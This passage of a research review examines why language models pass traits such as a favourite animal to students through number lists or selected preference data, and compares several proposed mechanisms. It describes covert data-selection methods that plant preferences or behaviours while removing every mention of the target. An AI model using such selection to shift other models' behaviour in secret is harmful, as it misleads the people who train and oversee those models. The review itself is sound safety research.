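H is the entropy of the teacher's replies, the loss that even a perfect copy would have because the replies are partly random. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

If we keep the original weights and vary only the prompt, the teacher's own prompt reproduces the teacher exactly, so its KL is zero, the lowest possible value. Another prompt could match this only by producing the same probabilities for the replies to the number requests, and Hu and colleagues prove that none does under mild conditions on the weights. The proof also assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and sampling at a temperature of 1.

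This argument led to the search that named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. The group also ran several other search methods, some of which ended in gibberish. The table shows averages across the cat, dog, eagle and owl lists, and its last column shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct names the target animal under each prompt.

| System prompt | Loss on unseen lists | Names the animal |
|---|---|---|
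| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |
| Recovered by Hu's method | 0.437 | 88% |
| Best gibberish | 0.452 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% |

In predicting the teacher's numbers, the gibberish closed 60% of the gap between the default prompt and the teacher's own, but barely changed the model's favourite animal. The readable prompts closed 75% of the gap and changed the favourite animal almost completely. A model can therefore get much better at predicting a cat-loving teacher's numbers without coming to prefer cats. The same can happen when a student is trained, which may be why so many students learn the numbers and not the preference. This also helps explain how the method could recover the animal from lists that had hardly changed the two Llama students.

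Context distillation describes what the student is trained to imitate, but not whether it does so through a steering vector, links between tokens or some other mechanism. A prompted teacher's animal can be recovered with 128 trainable input vectors but not with a single vector in the residual stream, which suggests that the student needs to imitate something more complex than the effect of adding one fixed vector. Hu's method also recovered traits from steered teachers, so a prompt can at least approximate a steering vector, even if the reverse is harder.

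The account doesn't explain why 23 should bring out cats in subliminal prompting. It does suggest a way to check whether "You love 23" and "You love cats" have similar effects beyond the question about animals. One could give the original model the 23 prompt and measure its loss on a cat-loving teacher's lists. If the two prompts share a mechanism, this loss should be lower than with prompts about other numbers. An empty prompt would not be a fair comparison, because any number prompt would make the model expect that number too often. Hu and colleagues didn't try prompts like "You love 23" in this way.

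### Log-linearity

The steering account is about a model's activations. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data: A General Mechanism via Log-Linearity*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) avoid the model's insides altogether and look only at the probabilities of whole replies. Syla and Li, whose lecture notes explain the theory, write its central assumption as

log Pr[r | p, s] ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

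The brackets mean a dot product. The vector φ(s) represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) represents a request *p* and a reply *r*. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of request and reply. The assumption is that vectors of only about 10,000 numbers can reproduce most of that table.

The evidence for this comes from *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), which studied similar tables for a range of models. The approximation error fell as a power law as the vectors were allowed to be longer. Untrained models lacked this low-rank structure, which emerged during pretraining.

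Under this assumption, a prompt about owls amounts to a direction, v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt). Its effect on any reply is

log Pr[r | p, owl prompt] − log Pr[r | p] ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩

If this is 0.02 for some list of numbers, the owl prompt makes that list about 2% more likely. For lists that the owl teacher writes, the average of the left-hand side is exactly the KL divergence between the teacher and the original model, which is positive if the prompt changes the numbers at all. So each list is, on average, weak evidence for the owl direction. Training on thousands of them should move the student's default representation, φ(no prompt), towards φ(owl prompt), if the ψ vectors stay roughly fixed.

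An idealised calculation shows how weak signals can add up to a strong one. If each ψ has length 1 and points in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, its component along v is typically about 0.01 in size, positive or negative. If we select 10,000 examples in which this component is positive, its average is 0.008, so the sum of the vectors has a component of 80 along v. The parts of the vectors at right angles to v mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 100. The cosine between the sum and v is therefore 0.62, although hardly any single example had a cosine above 0.03.

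Nothing in this calculation requires a teacher to write the data. One can pick examples with a positive score from an existing dataset, which Aden-Ali's group calls logit-linear selection. It works best on preference data, in which every request *p* comes with a preferred reply *r*⁺ and a rejected reply *r*⁻. The score is the amount by which the system prompt widens the gap between the two:

score = (log Pr[r⁺ | p, s] − log Pr[r⁻ | p, s]) − (log Pr[r⁺ | p] − log Pr[r⁻ | p])

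*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) scored a standard collection of preference data with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, kept the top tenth, and removed every example that mentioned the target animal. A student trained on the filtered data warned of "the elephant in the bushes" when asked for budgeting advice. Other selections, from data entirely in English, made students answer in another language.

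Shetty also gives an informal theorem. If the approximation holds and the ψ vectors stay fixed, any model that comes close to the best possible loss on the selected pairs will shift its preferences between replies, and this shift will correlate with the one the system prompt would have caused. The student has no system prompt, but it moves in the same direction as a model that does. The theorem guarantees only a correlation, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. If the ψ vectors moved freely during training, a student could fit the data without shifting its default behaviour.

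The theory treats "You love 23" like any other system prompt, with its own direction v₂₃. This prompt makes "cat" more likely if v₂₃ has a positive dot product with the ψ for the animal question and the answer "cat". The reverse effect, of a cat prompt on "23", depends on the dot product of v_cat with the ψ for the same question and the answer "23". These two products can differ, whereas the overlap between two output vectors is the same in both directions. Log-linearity is therefore consistent with the weak correlation of 0.109 between the two directions that Velmurugan measured in Llama 3.1.

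A weakness of the theory is that, with 10,000 dimensions available, it can accommodate almost any pattern of links between a thousand numbers and a few dozen animals, so it doesn't predict which animals will respond. For the two effects to share a mechanism, the directions v₂₃ and v_cat would have to be close enough for the 23 prompt to favour the same number lists as the cat prompt, as well as the same animal. One could estimate both directions from a model's log-probabilities without any training.

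### Why transfer seldom crosses models

Log-linearity seems to predict too much transfer between models. Syla and Li assume in their notes that the ψ vectors are roughly the same in different models, so data selected with one model should influence another. This happens with ordinary text. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to pick two sets of 25,000 preference pairs out of 740,000, one using a prompt about flattery and the other using a prompt about malice. Each set increased its trait in the OLMo model and in four unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post, also reports passing warm feelings about New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text.

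Number lists mostly don't affect other models this way. Blank and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a vector's effects into two kinds. Some follow from the vector's meaning, and other models share them because they have learned much the same language. Others come from accidental features of one model's weights. Ordinary text can carry both kinds, but a list of filtered numbers carries little of the first kind.

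They tested this by checking whether steering a model helps it predict another model's output. They extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, then steered each model with its own vectors and measured its loss on lists from both models. Steering reliably improved each model's predictions of its own lists, but steering OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's lists worse. When two OLMo models shared an origin, however, steering each one improved its predictions of the other's lists. Steering OLMo had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text, which fits the account less well because the shared meaning should have helped there.

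Hadley and Gultepe approached the accidents from the other side, by adding more of them. They changed every weight matrix *W* in Gemma 2B to

W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the typical spread of the weights, ε is random noise and σ is 0.10. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a σ of 0.15 and left out the attention weights. The same noisy copy then served as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful associations, such as cats with nine lives, the noise should have drowned them out. Instead, the rise in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds.

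On this view, the teacher works roughly like a random function from prompts to numbers. A student can recover the prompt from the numbers only if it has the same function, which requires nearly the same weights. The view also implies that a tiger prompt and a lion prompt needn't produce similar numbers, whereas *The Balloon Effect* found that prompts about large animals tend to produce larger numbers. Prompts and numbers probably have both arbitrary and meaningful links, and the meaningful ones are probably too weak or too general to pass on a preference for a particular animal.

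The noise experiment is suggestive, but noise might simply make a model easier to influence, whatever the source of the signal. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help separate these explanations. Their accidental links would no longer match, so transfer should fall if it depends on those links. Hadley and Gultepe mention this test but didn't run it.

Prompting involves only one model, so there is no second model for it to match. But if accidental links between tokens also explain prompting, a number that makes Qwen favor cats should have no special effect on Llama, and adding noise to a model should change which numbers are effective. Learned associations, such as 747 with flight, should appear in both models and persist after noise is added. These checks require no training, so researchers could run them in an afternoon.

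### The case for two causes

Chauhan and Shah argue that both effects depend on the geometry of a model's weights but have different mechanisms. They think subliminal learning relies on the teacher and student sharing starting weights, while subliminal prompting relies on links within one model, which instruction training turns into behaviour.

Their evidence about fine-tuning comes from a small network that classifies handwritten digits, adapted from an experiment by Cloud's group. The network has an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer with 13 logits, 10 for the digits and 3 with no meaning. A teacher and a student start with identical weights. The teacher learns to classify digits using the 10 digit logits. The student then trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's 3 meaningless logits. Although nothing trains the student's digit logits, it classified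 54.3% of real digits correctly in the main experiment, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

To find where this happens, Chauhan and Shah froze parts of the student during training. In these runs, the student scored 42.3% with nothing frozen, 15.2% with the input layer frozen, and 38.2% with the output layer frozen. The difference between 42.3% and 38.2% is within the noise. They infer that training adjusts the student's input layer until its hidden states line up with the teacher's, and that the output layer, which both networks inherited, then converts those states into digits.

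Other tests also suggest that alignment matters. When the teacher trained at ten times the learning rate, its weights moved far from the shared starting point and the student's score fell from 49.9% to 10.4%, though the teacher still classified about 95% of digits correctly. Averaging the meaningless logits of five teachers with different starting weights cut the student's score from 64.3% to 19.8%, though the logits still contained as much information about the digits.

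The unfrozen student's score varies across these experiments, from 42.3% to 54.3% to 64.3%. Chauhan and Shah attribute this to different sets of random seeds, but the spread within each set is only about one to six percentage points, so some other difference between the runs seems likely. The comparison between layers is safer because it comes from a single set of seeds. Freezing the input layer lowered the score more than freezing the output layer in all five runs.

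A larger problem is that the result doesn't favour two causes over one. Under the token entanglement account, the student also changes its hidden state while the output vectors stay fixed, and Madl found that a token preference passed to students whose whole output matrix was frozen. In the digit network, much as in entanglement, training on some logits moves the hidden state, and the fixed output vectors turn that movement into changes in other logits. If anything, this similarity makes a common mechanism seem more plausible.

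The contrast between links across models and links within one model is also weaker in the usual number-list experiment, because the prompted teacher has the same weights as the student before training. Transfer may require matching weights because the student needs the same internal links as the teacher. Those could be the same links that a number in a prompt activates.

Chauhan and Shah's digit network has no attention, system prompt or language, and they present its extension to language models as extrapolation. Their claim about prompting rests on comparing the base and instruction-trained versions of one small Llama model, with no intervention inside either. Researchers could test for two causes with the same pair. The base version barely responds to number prompts, but a steering vector could still give it a preference to pass on as a teacher. If students acquired that preference from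 its number lists, subliminal learning wouldn't depend on whatever instruction training adds to prompting, which would be evidence for separate mechanisms.

### Which accounts have faced a number prompt?

Token entanglement is the only one of these accounts that researchers have examined closely with both methods. Zur's group tested it with number prompts and teachers' lists, and Velmurugan compared number prompts with output vectors and hidden states. Chauhan and Shah also ran number prompts, but they intervened only in the digit network. Blank's group, Morgulis and Hewitt, Hadley and Gultepe, Hu's group and Aden-Ali's group tested their accounts only on training data. Zhao and Zhong came closest to linking the two effects, but found only weak correlations.

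A single experiment could test several accounts. Experimenters would tell a Qwen teacher that it loves 23, have it write number lists, and train a student on them. If the 23 prompt puts the teacher into something like a cat-loving state, the student should come to prefer cats, even though no one mentioned them. This result would also fit token entanglement, because the lists would be full of 23s, so the experimenters would then repeat the training with every 23 masked. Masking should remove the preference for cats if the 23s carry it, but the preference should largely survive if the student is copying a broader internal state.
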